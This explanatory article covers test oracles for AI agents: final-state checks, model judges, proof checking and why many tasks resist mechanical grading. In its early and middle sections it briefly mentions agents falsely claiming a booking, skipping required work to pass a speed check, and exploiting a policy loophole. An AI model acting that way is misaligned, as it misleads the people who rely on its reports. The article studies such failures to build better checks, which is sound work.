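# Which agent tasks lack a mechanical check of success, and how to oversee them

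## What is a test oracle, and when does a task have none?

A test oracle is any procedure, program or person that decides whether an observed result is acceptable. The term comes from software testing, where it is usually easy to run a program but often hard to know whether its output is right. Testers have studied the difficulty of obtaining a reliable oracle, which they call the test oracle problem, since the late 1970s. The problem also arises with AI agents, which are programs in which a language model is given a goal, chooses an action such as a database query or a file edit, observes what happens, and chooses again. Companies that want to accept agents' work without a person reading all of it can do so only where another program can distinguish success from failure.

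A program may be able to check only part of a task. In an example from *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a testing guide by the AI company Anthropic, an agent must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. A program can look in the company's database afterward to see whether the ticket is marked "resolved" and the refund "processed". This final-state check doesn't rely on what the agent told the customer, because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Other checks use the trajectory, the record of what the agent did and observed, to see whether it called the tool that verifies the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less, and finished within ten turns of conversation. But the agent should also show empathy and explain the resolution clearly. The database doesn't record either, so Anthropic has a second language model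 grade them using a rubric, a written list of criteria.

Even the mechanical checks that are available verify less than they seem to. A refund with the status "processed" may have gone to someone who had no right to it, and an agent that called the identity tool may have ignored the result.

### Programs without an oracle

William Howden introduced the term in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). Three years later he described an oracle as an "external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness", and said it could consist of tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of the requirements. Michael Bolton, a software tester who quotes the passage on his site DevelopSense, objects to the word "correctness". A calculator that shows the right sum in white digits on a white background is useless even though its answer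 is correct. A desktop clock that drifts by a few tenths of a second is still good enough for its users. "Acceptable" is the safer word, though somebody must still decide what is acceptable.

Testers had mostly assumed that they could recognize a correct output. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, Elaine Weyuker (1982) named this belief the oracle assumption and argued that it often fails. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if one exists in principle but takes too many resources to use in practice. The name is a little misleading, because testers can run such a program but have no practical way to tell whether its output is correct. Researchers now use "non-testable" and "oracle problem" interchangeably, according to *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018). The study divides the oracle's work into two steps, predicting the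 expected outcome and comparing the actual output with it. This division helps explain Weyuker's three classes of non-testable program.

Some programs exist to find an answer that nobody has, so the tester cannot predict the output. The same is true when a company asks an agent to find out why its sales fell. Other programs produce too much output for anyone to compare all of it with a prediction, even if a person could check any single line. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that an agent's trajectory on one long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In Weyuker's remaining class, the tester misunderstands what the program should do and compares its output with the wrong prediction. This is perhaps the most treacherous case, because an oracle appears to exist and gives definite verdicts. Anthropic describes an example from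 Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks for agents. An audit showed that if a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests look in one particular place, an agent can do exactly what the task asks and still fail.

A tester without an oracle may still know something about the answer. Weyuker's example is a program that computes sines. Suppose the tester does not know sin 42° but remembers that sin 30° = 0.5 and sin 45° = 0.7071. The sine increases all the way from 0° to 90°, so sin 42° must be less than 0.7071. Its graph also bends downward over that range, and therefore lies above the straight line that joins any two of its points. At 42° the line from 30° to 45° has the height

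0.5 + (12/15) × (0.7071 − 0.5) = 0.6657.

So the answer lies between 0.6657 and 0.7071. If the program prints 3, it is certainly wrong. An output of 0.69 is also wrong, since the true value is 0.6691, but the tester has no grounds to reject it because it falls inside the interval.

A check of this sort is a partial oracle, which can show that some results are wrong but not that a result is right. Experts often check results in the same way. An accountant who sees a program report an oil company's total assets as $300 knows at once that the figure is wrong, but might well accept a figure in the billions that was off by a tenth. Weyuker warned that experts accept plausible errors, and she listed what the documentation of a non-testable program should record so that users would know how much the tests had established.

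### Sound and complete oracles

Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, put these ideas into symbols. They start from a test activity sequence, which consists of things the tester does to a system (stimuli) and things the tester observes about it (responses). Both terms are broad. The contents of a database can be a stimulus, and running time or power consumption can be a response. An oracle *D* is then a partial function from test activity sequences to true or false:

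*D* : test activity sequences ⇀ {true, false}

"Partial" means that for some sequences *D* may give no verdict at all. Barr and colleagues set beside it a ground truth *G*, an imaginary oracle that covers every sequence and is always right. Nobody has access to *G* except in trivial cases, but it allows two definitions:

- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*). Whatever the check accepts really is right, so there are no false passes.
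- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*). The check accepts whatever is right, so there are no false fails.

It is easy to make a check sound by having it reject everything, or complete by having it accept everything. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) had already defined the two properties in much the same way, and it calls an oracle with both of them "perfect". According to the paper, testers design most oracles to be complete, but oracles are rarely sound in practice because they typically check only some of a program's outputs and stored data and miss any fault in the rest. The final-state check on the refund has this weakness. False fails also occur, as when an oracle that expects 1⅓ rejects 1.3334 even though the application needs no greater accuracy.

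Whether the sine check is sound depends on what the tester does with a value inside the interval. If the tester records "true", the check is complete but unsound, and 0.69 is a false pass. If the tester instead leaves *D* undefined there and uses the check only to reject, the check never produces a false pass or a false fail, but it never accepts anything either. Automated pipelines tend to record "true", because they must return a verdict on every task and they count a task as a success if no check has failed. Many false passes probably begin this way, when a partial oracle gives no verdict and somebody records a pass.

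People can disagree about the ground truth for an agent's task. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the result better for the user than the expected one. If the customer's interest defines success, this was a false fail, but an airline that hadn't intended the loophole might say the check was correct.

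Barr and colleagues also define a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1. It is probabilistically sound if

P(*D̃*(*w*) = 1) > ½ + ε ⇒ *G*(*w*),

and probabilistically complete if the implication runs the other way. Here ε is a margin large enough to distinguish the oracle from a coin toss. With such a margin, a tester can put the same case *w* to the oracle many times and reach any desired level of confidence. The definition suits a language model that acts as a judge and varies in its answers, but repetition removes only the variation. Take a judge that accepts one particular wrong result nine times out of ten. It is not probabilistically sound, and a majority vote over a hundred of its answers makes the false pass all but certain.

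### Where a verdict comes from

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them into four groups. The table adds agent examples to their scheme.

| Group | What the verdict rests on | Publications | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal specification of the intended behavior | 317 | The refund has the status "processed" and does not exceed $100 |
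| Derived | Documentation, earlier runs or another version of the system | 245 | After an agent repairs a bug, the tests that passed before still pass |
| Implicit | General knowledge that holds for nearly every program | 76 | The code that the agent wrote crashes, or the agent falls into an infinite loop |
| None | No usable artifact, so a person must decide | 56 | Experts decide whether an agent's research report is comprehensive |

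The counts show where researchers have worked, but they are a poor guide to which oracles testers have. According to Barr and colleagues, most testers in industry have no formal specification or automated partial oracle, and check results by hand. The smallest group of papers therefore covers the most common situation. The methods in this group mostly aim to save the human's time by reducing the number and length of test cases or making them easier to read.

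A derived oracle is only as reliable as its source. If the old version of a program contains a bug, a comparison with that version will treat the bug as correct behavior. Derived oracles also include pseudo-oracles, which are independently written second versions of a program, and metamorphic relations, which must hold between the results of several runs. Implicit oracles need no knowledge of the particular task, though they have exceptions, such as when a tool for finding crashes causes one as intended. They probably catch less in agents than in ordinary software. Huo and colleagues observe that a traditional program throws an exception at the point of failure, whereas an agent can fail silently and produce a wrong or unsafe output many steps after the bad decision that caused it.

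Language models have added a new source of verdicts since that survey. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model writes the oracle or acts as one. It identifies seven sources of authority for verdicts, six of which correspond to something in the earlier survey. The seventh is the model's own knowledge, which is the main source in 17 of the studies, while 35 rely chiefly on a written description of the intended behavior. Mughal and Bilal stress the need to separate the source of a verdict from the mechanism that produces it. In the refund example, a model that judges empathy against a rubric uses criteria that a person supplied and can defend. If the same model is asked only "was this a good reply?", it relies on what it learned in training, and a customer who disputes the verdict has no stated criteria to examine.

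### Judging an action instead of a program

Barr and colleagues' formalism includes a stimulus called the reliable reset, which returns a component to its starting state. The usual notation *p*(*i*), for the result of program *p* on input *i*, assumes such a reset, because without one a second run would start from the state the first left behind. Test environments for agents reproduce this condition. In the benchmark that *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) audits, the reward function finds the expected final state by replaying a reference solution in the same environment. *PreAct* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's successful run into a reusable program. Before storing the program, the system resets the environment, replays the program there, and requires both an error-free replay and a pass from the benchmark's evaluator. The evaluator alone would pass a program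 whose actions did nothing if the environment still held the right state from an earlier step.

Outside a test environment, there may be no way to reset after an action. Checking by replay performs the action a second time, and *PreAct* acknowledges that sending a message or charging a card would need a different check. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own context, which its operator can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which is only partly recoverable. However, *Measuring agent autonomy* reports that only 0.8% of actions in Anthropic's usage data appeared irreversible. Reversibility can limit the harm from an error, but it doesn't supply an oracle, because someone still has to notice that an action was wrong before anyone will undo it.

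Repeating the task would also measure the agent's reliability, but the customer wants to know whether one refund was correct. Agents vary from one attempt to the next, and one that succeeds in 75% of its attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). Judging a single action is in one way easier than testing a program, because a tester has to argue from a finite number of runs to all possible inputs. But a tester who misses a fault on one input may still find it with another, and whoever checks a refund has only one chance to notice that it went to the wrong person. A deployed agent also usually comes without a reference solution. The people who build a benchmark write one in advance, but a company that already had the solution to each request would have little reason to use the agent.

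A check on an action is also limited to the evidence the action leaves. Some effects may be in another company's systems, which the check cannot access. The agent may also reach a correct final state in an unacceptable way, such as by paying a refund before verifying the customer's identity. The trajectory, which records the agent's steps, can help reveal this second problem if the record is genuine. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) separately requires that the evidence given to the oracle come from the execution being judged, and that the recipient of a log establish this too when someone else ran the agent.

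## Which agent tasks can a program judge?

An executable success criterion is a test oracle that runs as a program, without human judgment. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists how 78 agent benchmarks judge success. Programs alone judge 40 of them. Another 15 combine a program with a model judge, which is a language model that evaluates other systems' work. Model judges alone decide 21, and human experts decide two. Programs alone judge four of the five benchmarks for customer service and commerce, but only one of the 12 that cover professional work across several fields. Because people who build benchmarks prefer tasks they can check, programs can probably judge less than half of the work that companies would like to hand over to agents.

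These programs compare an answer with a stored one, run tests, inspect the state an agent leaves behind, measure a quantity, or check a proof.

### Stored answers and tests

*Ignorance or Incompetence?* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical comparison with a stored answer. The agent must return its result in a specified structure. The checking program parses the result, recomputes the reference value with a separate implementation, and compares the two, usually with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ for decimals.

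A stored answer is a fair standard only if the agent has access to everything that determines it. The 15 tasks in this study depend on private conventions, such as whether to divide by 235 or 240 when calculating a baseline. If the convention is 235, an agent that divides by 240 fails, even though its answer is sensible and only about 2% off. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 passed 68.0% of its attempts when it had a short document of the conventions, and none when it had the same instructions without the document. Some of the rejected answers may have been defensible.

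A program that compares only answers also leaves the agent's steps unchecked. CRMArena, a benchmark in which agents query a company's customer records, scores only the submitted answer. Xu and colleagues point out that a correct answer there doesn't establish that the queries were correct.

A program can test an agent's code changes by running the code. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from problem reports on the code-sharing site GitHub, gives the agent a report and the relevant code repository, and the agent returns a patch. The test software applies the patch in an isolated environment, then runs tests for the reported defect and for behavior that worked before. Somebody must supply the right version of the repository, the software it depends on, and the tests. But the patch doesn't have to resemble a stored solution, so the agent can fix the defect in a way nobody anticipated.

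Tests cover only the inputs they contain. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) studied agents that write their own software tools, and 215 of 222 such tools scored zero on inputs the agents had not seen. Hand-written reference tools got full marks on all of the tests, so the tests were possible to pass.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's benchmark scores a task only if it has an expected output or its own checking program, and 51 of the 64 graded tasks do. These include 38 of the 40 tasks that call for a new tool, reuse one or repeat an earlier job, but only 13 of the 24 that chain several tools or contain malformed inputs. A pipeline that records a pass whenever no check has failed would have passed all 13 unscored tasks.

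### Building a final-state check

A final-state check suits tasks in which the agent is supposed to change something. In one task from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the agent has to send a text message. The test software starts an emulated phone in a known state. After the agent has used the phone, a program checks whether its message database contains the intended message, regardless of which buttons the agent pressed.

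The check must also cover what should have stayed the same, since an agent could send the right message and delete ten others. WorkBench, which simulates office software, compares five databases with the correct outcome and counts unwanted changes. These checks require an environment that can be reset, a description of the right end state, and access to every place the agent's actions leave a trace.

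*UI-Mate* (2026), by the Tencent Hy Frontier Team, describes how to produce such checks in bulk for training agents that operate a computer through its screen. A generator sets up the files and applications, and constructs both the initial state *E*₀ and a finished reference state *E*\*. A separate agent writes the check *R* from the task's specification, without seeing how the generator reached the finished state. The check must then satisfy

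*R*(*E*₀) = 0 and *R*(*E*\*) = 1.

The condition on *E*₀ excludes a check that accepts everything and a task already complete at the start. The condition on *E*\* excludes a check that rejects everything.

However, the two conditions determine the check's result for only two end states, and an agent may reach thousands of others. Suppose a customer has placed two orders of $80 each, and the agent must refund the one that arrived damaged. A check that looks for a processed refund of $80 on the customer's account returns 0 on the untouched database and 1 on the reference state, but it also returns 1 if the agent refunds the wrong order. If the check also requires the ticket note to match the reference state word for word, it rejects an agent that phrased the note differently. The reference state may also be wrong. If the instruction included the shipping fee and both the generator and the check's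 author overlooked it, the two conditions still hold, but the check rejects the correct refund. *UI-Mate* calls this a shared "semantic blind spot".

So *UI-Mate* adds two probes, which a process independent of the generator constructs. The table applies all four test states to the refund.

| State given to the check | Refund example | Required verdict | What a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
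| Untouched start | No refund | 0 | The check passes an agent that did nothing |
| Reference end state | The damaged order refunded | 1 | The check rejects the model solution |
| Hard negative (a finished state with a plausible error) | The other order refunded | 0 | False passes |
| Alternative positive (a different legitimate completion) | The damaged order refunded, with the note in other words | 1 | False fails |

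If a check gives a wrong verdict, the system may repair the check, the environment or the reference state, or the instruction if the goal is ambiguous. The repaired task must pass all the tests again. Probes cover only a sample of possible end states, so a check that judges every probe correctly can still be wrong about other end states.

OSWorkerBench, a set of 100 office tasks that the same team built, applies this method with more cases per task. Its builders fix the expected score of each test state before they run the check. The states include half-finished work, wrong values, missing prerequisites and agents that did too much. Human reviewers then compare the scores with what several real agents did. For 88 of the tasks the check reads the stored state of the applications, and the other 12 need special programs for spreadsheets, images, documents or conditional workflows. On average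 a check has 4.86 checkpoints, which yield a progress score

*S* = Σ *wᵢcᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*,

where *cᵢ* is the score on checkpoint *i*, between 0 and 1, and *wᵢ* is its weight. Strict success requires every final-state condition to hold. The team's own model reached 76.9% on progress but only 41.0% on strict success. For automatic acceptance the strict figure is the relevant one, since a person has to find and finish whatever the agent left undone.

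*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) takes its reference from an actual run. Its pipeline writes the rules for the final answer and the required changes before any agent attempts the task, so that the rules cannot be based on one particular solution. A separate agent then tries the task with only the public instructions and tools. If it succeeds, the pipeline replays the recorded run from the initial state. The pipeline also tests whether the check rejects incorrect and incomplete outcomes. A recorded run provides evidence that an agent can complete the task with the tools it has, which a constructed end state may not.

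HERA is mainly about tasks that an agent should decline. Its pipeline takes a solvable task and changes one condition, such as the authorization for an action, while keeping the request the same. The correct verdict is then harder to establish, because a failed run doesn't show that a task is impossible the way a successful run shows that it is possible. So the pipeline searches for other tools and permitted workarounds, and it requires that undoing the change make the task solvable again.

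Pairing the two versions prevents an agent from scoring well by giving up. When Luo and colleagues added an instruction about abstaining, the model GPT-5.6-Luna correctly declined 68.3% of the impossible tasks, up from 61.7%. But it completed 63.3% of the possible ones, down from 68.3%.

### Measuring a quantity

In some tasks, the agent must maximize or minimize a quantity. In E-Commerce Bench, an agent runs a simulated store for a year, and its score is the store's total assets at the end. The program only needs to start the simulator, pass on the agent's decisions and read the result. A program can measure running time just as easily if the inputs and hardware are fixed, but it must also test whether the code is correct, because code can run faster by skipping required work. To judge success from a measurement, someone must first choose a threshold or a rival to compare it with.

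Even an exact measurement may miss what the user cares about. CADBench, a benchmark from MIT for computer-aided design, gives an agent images or a surface model of an object and has it write a program that reconstructs the shape. One of the scores is intersection over union, the volume that the two solids *A* and *B* share divided by the volume they cover together:

IoU = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

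For example, if a 100 × 100 × 10 mm plate has a single bolt hole 5 mm wide, the hole occupies about 196 of the 100,000 cubic millimeters. An agent that leaves it out still scores 0.998, even though the plate can't be bolted to anything.

### Programs and model judges together

Professional work often ends in a report or a presentation, and a program can check only some of the requirements for these. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) introduces WorkForge, a system that has built 16,665 such tasks with an average of 21.9 criteria each. WorkForge collects real files, extracts facts from them, and derives both the task and its criteria from those facts. The program score is the share of program-checked criteria that the result meets. A model judge scores the result from 0 to 10 on each remaining criterion, and WorkForge keeps the average of those scores separate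 from the program score.

In the paper's worked example, an agent must advise an investment committee on which stock-market factors still earn a premium. A program checks eight of the task's 23 criteria, and a model judge checks the other 15. For example, the program checks that the workbook opens and contains data, and that the agent gives July 1989 as the start of the emerging-market series. The judge decides whether the analysis compares regions over a common period and whether it treats the code −99.99 as a missing value.

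This division seems partly a matter of convenience. A program could easily search the delivered data for −99.99. But the check on the start date looks for the value 198907 near words such as "Emerging" and "start", which is weak evidence that the agent used the series correctly.

The two scores seem to catch different failures. The researchers trained a model on each of three sets of 1,000 trajectories, selected for scoring at least 0.7 from a program, from a judge, or on the mean of the two. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, the models scored 14.9, 15.6 and 22.1 respectively. This is a single comparison at a small scale, but the gap is large, and the models ranked in the same order on APEX-Agents, another workplace benchmark.

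How a system combines its criteria matters as much as who judges them. With an equal-weighted mean, a perfect program score and 0.4 from the judge reach the threshold of 0.7, so weak analysis can get through on correct file formats. For free-form work, Tian and colleagues propose the opposite rule, a reward that multiplies the verdicts *vₖ*, each 0 or 1:

*R* = *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₖ.

The reward is zero if the agent fails any criterion. If an agent had a 95% chance of meeting each of 22 criteria, independently of the others, it would pass about 32% of the time (0.95²²). None of the 15 tasks in the experiment needed a model judge, so the experiment did not test this rule on work judged by a model.

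### Checking a proof

Proof checking is the strongest case. Lean is a programming language in which a proof is a piece of code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that

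if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(*s*) = ½.

The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified it as correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, sets out four criteria: the formal statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves exactly that statement, and the proof is valid.

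Programs settled the last three. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and the kernel accepted them all. The main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that quietly assumes its conclusion. Sutherland also compared the copy of Mathlib with the official one byte for byte, to check that no one had altered a definition. Two programs then confirmed that the final theorem matches the statement in Mathlib. Several independently written checkers, in different programming languages, verified the whole proof again in case the kernel itself had a fault.

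Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on other computers and got the same result. He and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, an agent from the company whose model found the proof. This hardly weakens the evidence, because the kernels determined whether the proof passed, and Rubinstein published his scripts so anyone can rerun them.

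People had to judge the remaining criterion, which was whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. A kernel can check that a proof supports the statement, but not that the statement has the intended meaning. This judgment was easier because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the statement more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had also examined it closely.

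Alpöge's release also proves a generalized hypothesis about related functions, Dirichlet *L*-functions, and the statements about them were new. Artificial Wasteland's web page *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements clause by clause and shows how much can depend on one symbol. Two of the statements use a strict inequality that excludes genuine zeros with real part 0. If the inequality were "greater than or equal to", the statements would be false and the kernel would have rejected any proof of them. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a statement that accidentally covered only some of the relevant zeros would be weaker and easier to prove, and every checker would accept the proof. Rubinstein therefore set out the theorems exactly as they stand in Lean and explained why they express the two hypotheses.

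The kernel's verdict also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. Mathematicians knew the theorem was true before they had a version of the argument they could follow. Rubinstein's readable account of the proof had reached 265 pages by November 22, and it still reduced the argument to 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove outright.

### What these tasks have in common

In all of these tasks, someone can define success before seeing the result, in terms that a program can evaluate. The program can also access all the evidence the criterion mentions, such as a patch, a message database or a proof. Success depends only on what exists when the agent stops. E-Commerce Bench can score a year of business only because its simulator runs faster than real time.

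The tasks differ in how much their builders must prepare. A stored answer requires somebody to solve the task first, or to write a program that does. A final-state check usually needs a resettable environment, a known start and a reference end state, and each new task needs its own. A proof checker needs no reference solution, which is why it could judge an answer to a question that had been open since 1859. People had to read the twenty or so lines that state the theorems, and the kernel checked the other 17 million. Few office tasks allow so much automatic checking for so little human work. Before a program can judge a single refund ticket, the builder has to describe the customer, the orders, the right refund and several plausible wrong ones.

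## Which agent tasks can no program judge, and why?

A program can judge a task only if somebody can define success in advance and all the evidence is available when the agent stops. At least eight causes can prevent one of these conditions from being met. More money or time can solve some of them, such as reviewers having too much to read, but not others, such as reviewers disagreeing.

### Evidence that costs too much or comes too late

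Suppose a law firm has an agent sort 400,000 emails for a lawsuit and set aside those that the client may lawfully withhold. A lawyer could check any single decision in two minutes, but checking them all would take more than 13,000 hours. The firm could overcome this problem of too much output by paying lawyers for all those hours, but then it would have little reason to use the agent. As *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* points out, an answer key or a good set of tests, prepared once, makes every later check quick and easy. That helps when many agents attempt the same task, but the firm has only one such lawsuit.

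Other outcomes are known only months after the work. In a comment on *Benchmarking Real Work*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, an engineer who keeps online services running wants to know whether any code change an agent makes will survive new traffic and later changes, or set off an alarm at 2 a.m. A test run on the day of delivery can't include next year's traffic. Waiting would solve this problem, and spending more money mostly wouldn't, but the company has to accept or reject the change today.

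Sometimes waiting for the outcome is dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the Alignment Team at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares this problem to testing a drug. Giving the drug to a patient is the most informative test, but the patient may die if the drug fails. A test in a petri dish is safe but less informative. The note is mainly about research on keeping very capable AI systems under control, where the direct test would be to deploy a system that might cause a catastrophe. More money or time wouldn't make that test acceptable, so danger is arguably a ninth cause.

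In another group of tasks, nobody knows the answer and there is no easy way to prove it. An agent that finds a security hole in a program can prove it by breaking in, but an agent that reports no holes has no comparable proof, because its claim covers every possible attack. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) connects tasks whose answers come with a certificate to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly even if finding them is slow. A successful break-in is such a certificate. A larger budget can pay for more attempted attacks and, for a small program, perhaps a formal proof. Without a formal proof, each failed attack only makes the report somewhat more credible. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checks without seeing any reference solution, allows a check to return no verdict as well as pass or fail, and no verdict would be the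 right result here.

Research often has the same difficulty. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026) describes how a medicine's cost-effectiveness is estimated for drug companies from clinical studies, economic models and indirect comparisons with other treatments. Elicit sells software for this work and tells its investors that there is no easy way to check how well anyone does it. The company benefits if the problem looks hard, but its claim is plausible because nobody has true values to compare the estimates with.

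### Evidence that does not exist

Suppose an agent writes renewal offers to a software company's customers, and 82% of them renew. To know what the offers achieved, the company has to know what would have happened otherwise. For customer *i* the effect is

*Yᵢ*(1) − *Yᵢ*(0),

where *Yᵢ*(1) is 1 if the customer renews after the agent's offer and 0 if not, and *Yᵢ*(0) is the same for the company's usual offer. Each customer gets only one of the offers, so one of the two numbers never appears in any database.

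A company can test whether an agent's renewal offers work by sending them to a random half of its customers and comparing the two halves' renewal rates. Detecting a rise from 80% to 82% takes about 6,000 customers in each half, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the rise. A company that can pay for such an experiment can therefore measure the average effect of work that an agent repeats thousands of times, but not whether one particular offer made a difference. A company that asks an agent whether to buy a competitor makes only one decision, so it has no comparison group.

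Some relevant facts are not recorded by any system. Say an agent writes up a medical consultation from an audio recording. The doctor pressed on the patient's abdomen, felt it stiffen, and said nothing. A program can compare the agent's note with the transcript, but the most important finding isn't in either. The clinic can pay for a camera or ask doctors to speak their findings aloud, but this only helps with future consultations. Even then, a patient's private reluctance to take the prescribed drug may leave no record.

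Success can also require avoiding side effects that nobody listed. Suppose an agent is told to free storage space by deleting files that no one has opened for 11 months. A program can confirm that the space is free and that the files on a protected list are intact. Both checks can pass even though the annual tax report needs a deleted file that nobody thought to put on the list. WorkBench could count unwanted changes because the agent's entire environment was five databases. A larger budget can let a program compare more of a system before and after the task, but a person must still decide which changes were acceptable, and some effects will fall outside the comparison.

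### Success that nobody has defined

A written criterion may leave out part of what people want. In *Research Update* (2025), the evaluation organization METR gave agents real software issues and scored their code with tests the agents couldn't see. Its staff then read a sample of the submissions to judge whether the project could merge the code without substantial extra work. Passing the tests doesn't show this, because maintainers also care about things such as documentation and readable code.

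Finding out whether a criterion is wrong can itself be hard. *SpecGuard* (2026) examines 349 SWE-bench tasks with a disputed test assertion, a line in the tests that specifies what the program must do. The model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to express each conflict formally and certify it. It succeeded in 55.0% of cases where the disputed assertion concerned the reported issue, but only 32.0% where it concerned something else, and 56.9% of the latter cases remained inconclusive. With time and money, people can fix the omissions they notice, but other omissions come to light only when an agent meets the criterion in a way its author hadn't imagined.

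Finally, competent judges may disagree. Suppose an agent ranks applications for a research grant, and two experienced reviewers would each put a different one first. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* gives a formal reason why no fixed program can settle such a case. In simplified notation, let *A*(*x*, *u*) be the set of acceptable results for task *x*, where *u* stands for whatever makes judges differ. A program accepts one fixed set of results, *V*(*x*). If

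*A*(*x*, *u*₁) ≠ *A*(*x*, *u*₂),

then *V*(*x*) can match at most one of the two sets, and the program misjudges some result from the point of view of at least one reviewer. Hiring ten more reviewers would measure the disagreement more precisely without removing it.

The funding agency could declare that a panel's majority decides, which replaces the original question with one that has an answer. Whether this is legitimate depends on what the agency wants to know. *LLM verification* (2025) separates properties whose ground truth is human judgment from those whose ground truth lies in the world. A survey of readers can establish whether they find a summary clear, but even a unanimous panel can be wrong about whether proposed research will work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that for some AI safety research tasks, human approval doesn't indicate correctness.

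### What "fuzzy" covers

*Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether the agent achieved it. An incomplete criterion or disagreement between judges makes the goal unclear. The other causes make success hard to check even when the goal is clear.

Treating verifiability as a matter of degree suits someone who builds benchmarks and has to budget for grading. The post suggests that all the grading of a task over its lifetime should cost about as much as having a person do the task once. If one grade costs 5% of that, the budget allows 20 grades. But the definition doesn't tell a company whether spending more would help. Having lawyers read more of the emails reduces uncertainty about the agent's sorting, while a tenth grant reviewer may add nothing. *LLM’s Verification Problem*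 (2026) handles this better by separating subjective tasks from those that are cheap or expensive to verify. It still has no obvious place for tasks that depend on a fact nobody recorded, since no amount of spending would recover it.

The post's examples of the fuzziest work are strategy documents and exploratory research, which are hard to assess with either a written rubric or a quick human evaluation. A strategy document is probably hard to judge for several reasons. Even if a company waits two years for the results, it won't know how another strategy would have done, and its directors may disagree about whether the results were good.

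A task may also look uncheckable until models get better at it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models, released over three years, on one research-reproduction task. The earliest models came nowhere near a correct result, and their work contained nothing a check could have scored. Someone who saw only those attempts might have concluded that the task could not be checked.

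### Ordinary tasks and their best checks

Most tasks have more than one of these causes. The table gives the main one for each.

| Task for an agent | Strongest available check | What the check leaves out | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software** | | | |
| Add a search function to an online shop | Tests find the right products for listed queries | Whether shoppers find it easy to use | Incomplete criterion |
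| Upgrade a library that many programs share | The tests of every known program pass | Scripts that nobody knew about | Unlisted side effects |
| Explain why a server fails about once a year | The fix stops a simulated failure | Whether the real failure has the same origin | No known answer |
| **Office work** | | | |
| Copy 50,000 paper invoices into the accounts | Totals agree with the bank's records | Invoices under the wrong heading | Too much output |
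| Arrange a meeting of eight people | All eight calendars are free | Two of them refuse to sit together | Unrecorded facts |
| Design slides for a product launch | The file opens and its figures match the source | Whether the slides look good | Judges disagree |
| **Research** | | | |
| Reproduce a published result | A program compares the numbers | Whether the agent used a sound method | Incomplete criterion |
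| Estimate a drug's cost-effectiveness | A program repeats the calculation | Whether the comparisons behind it hold | No known answer |
| Choose the next experiment | A search finds no earlier one like it | Whether it leads to anything | Late outcome |
| **Law** | | | |
| Find every precedent on a legal question | A database contains the cited cases | Cases that the agent missed | No cheap proof |
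| Draft a ten-year lease | Required clauses are present | How a court would read it in a dispute | Late outcome |
| Advise a client to settle a lawsuit | Citations and arithmetic are right | What a trial would have brought | Needs a comparison |
| **Medicine** | | | |
| Recommend a drug | Records show no allergy or interaction | Whether another drug would have worked better | Needs a comparison |
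| Decide whether a borderline scan needs a biopsy | The answer matches a panel's majority | Whether the dissenting doctors were right | Judges disagree |
| Summarize a 3,000-page patient file | Each quoted value appears in the file | Important findings that the summary omits | Too much to inspect |
| **Management** | | | |
| Negotiate a supplier's price | The signed price is below the limit | Whether the supplier would have taken less | Needs a comparison |
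| Write a company culture document | Every required topic appears | Whether employees act differently | Late outcome |
| Move staff records to a new system | Every record matches the old one | A payroll report that read the old system | Unlisted side effects |
| **Personal errands** | | | |
| Book a flight | The reservation has the right dates and price | The traveler hates departures at dawn | Incomplete criterion |
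| Buy a present for a friend | It arrived on time and within budget | The friend already owns one | Unrecorded facts |
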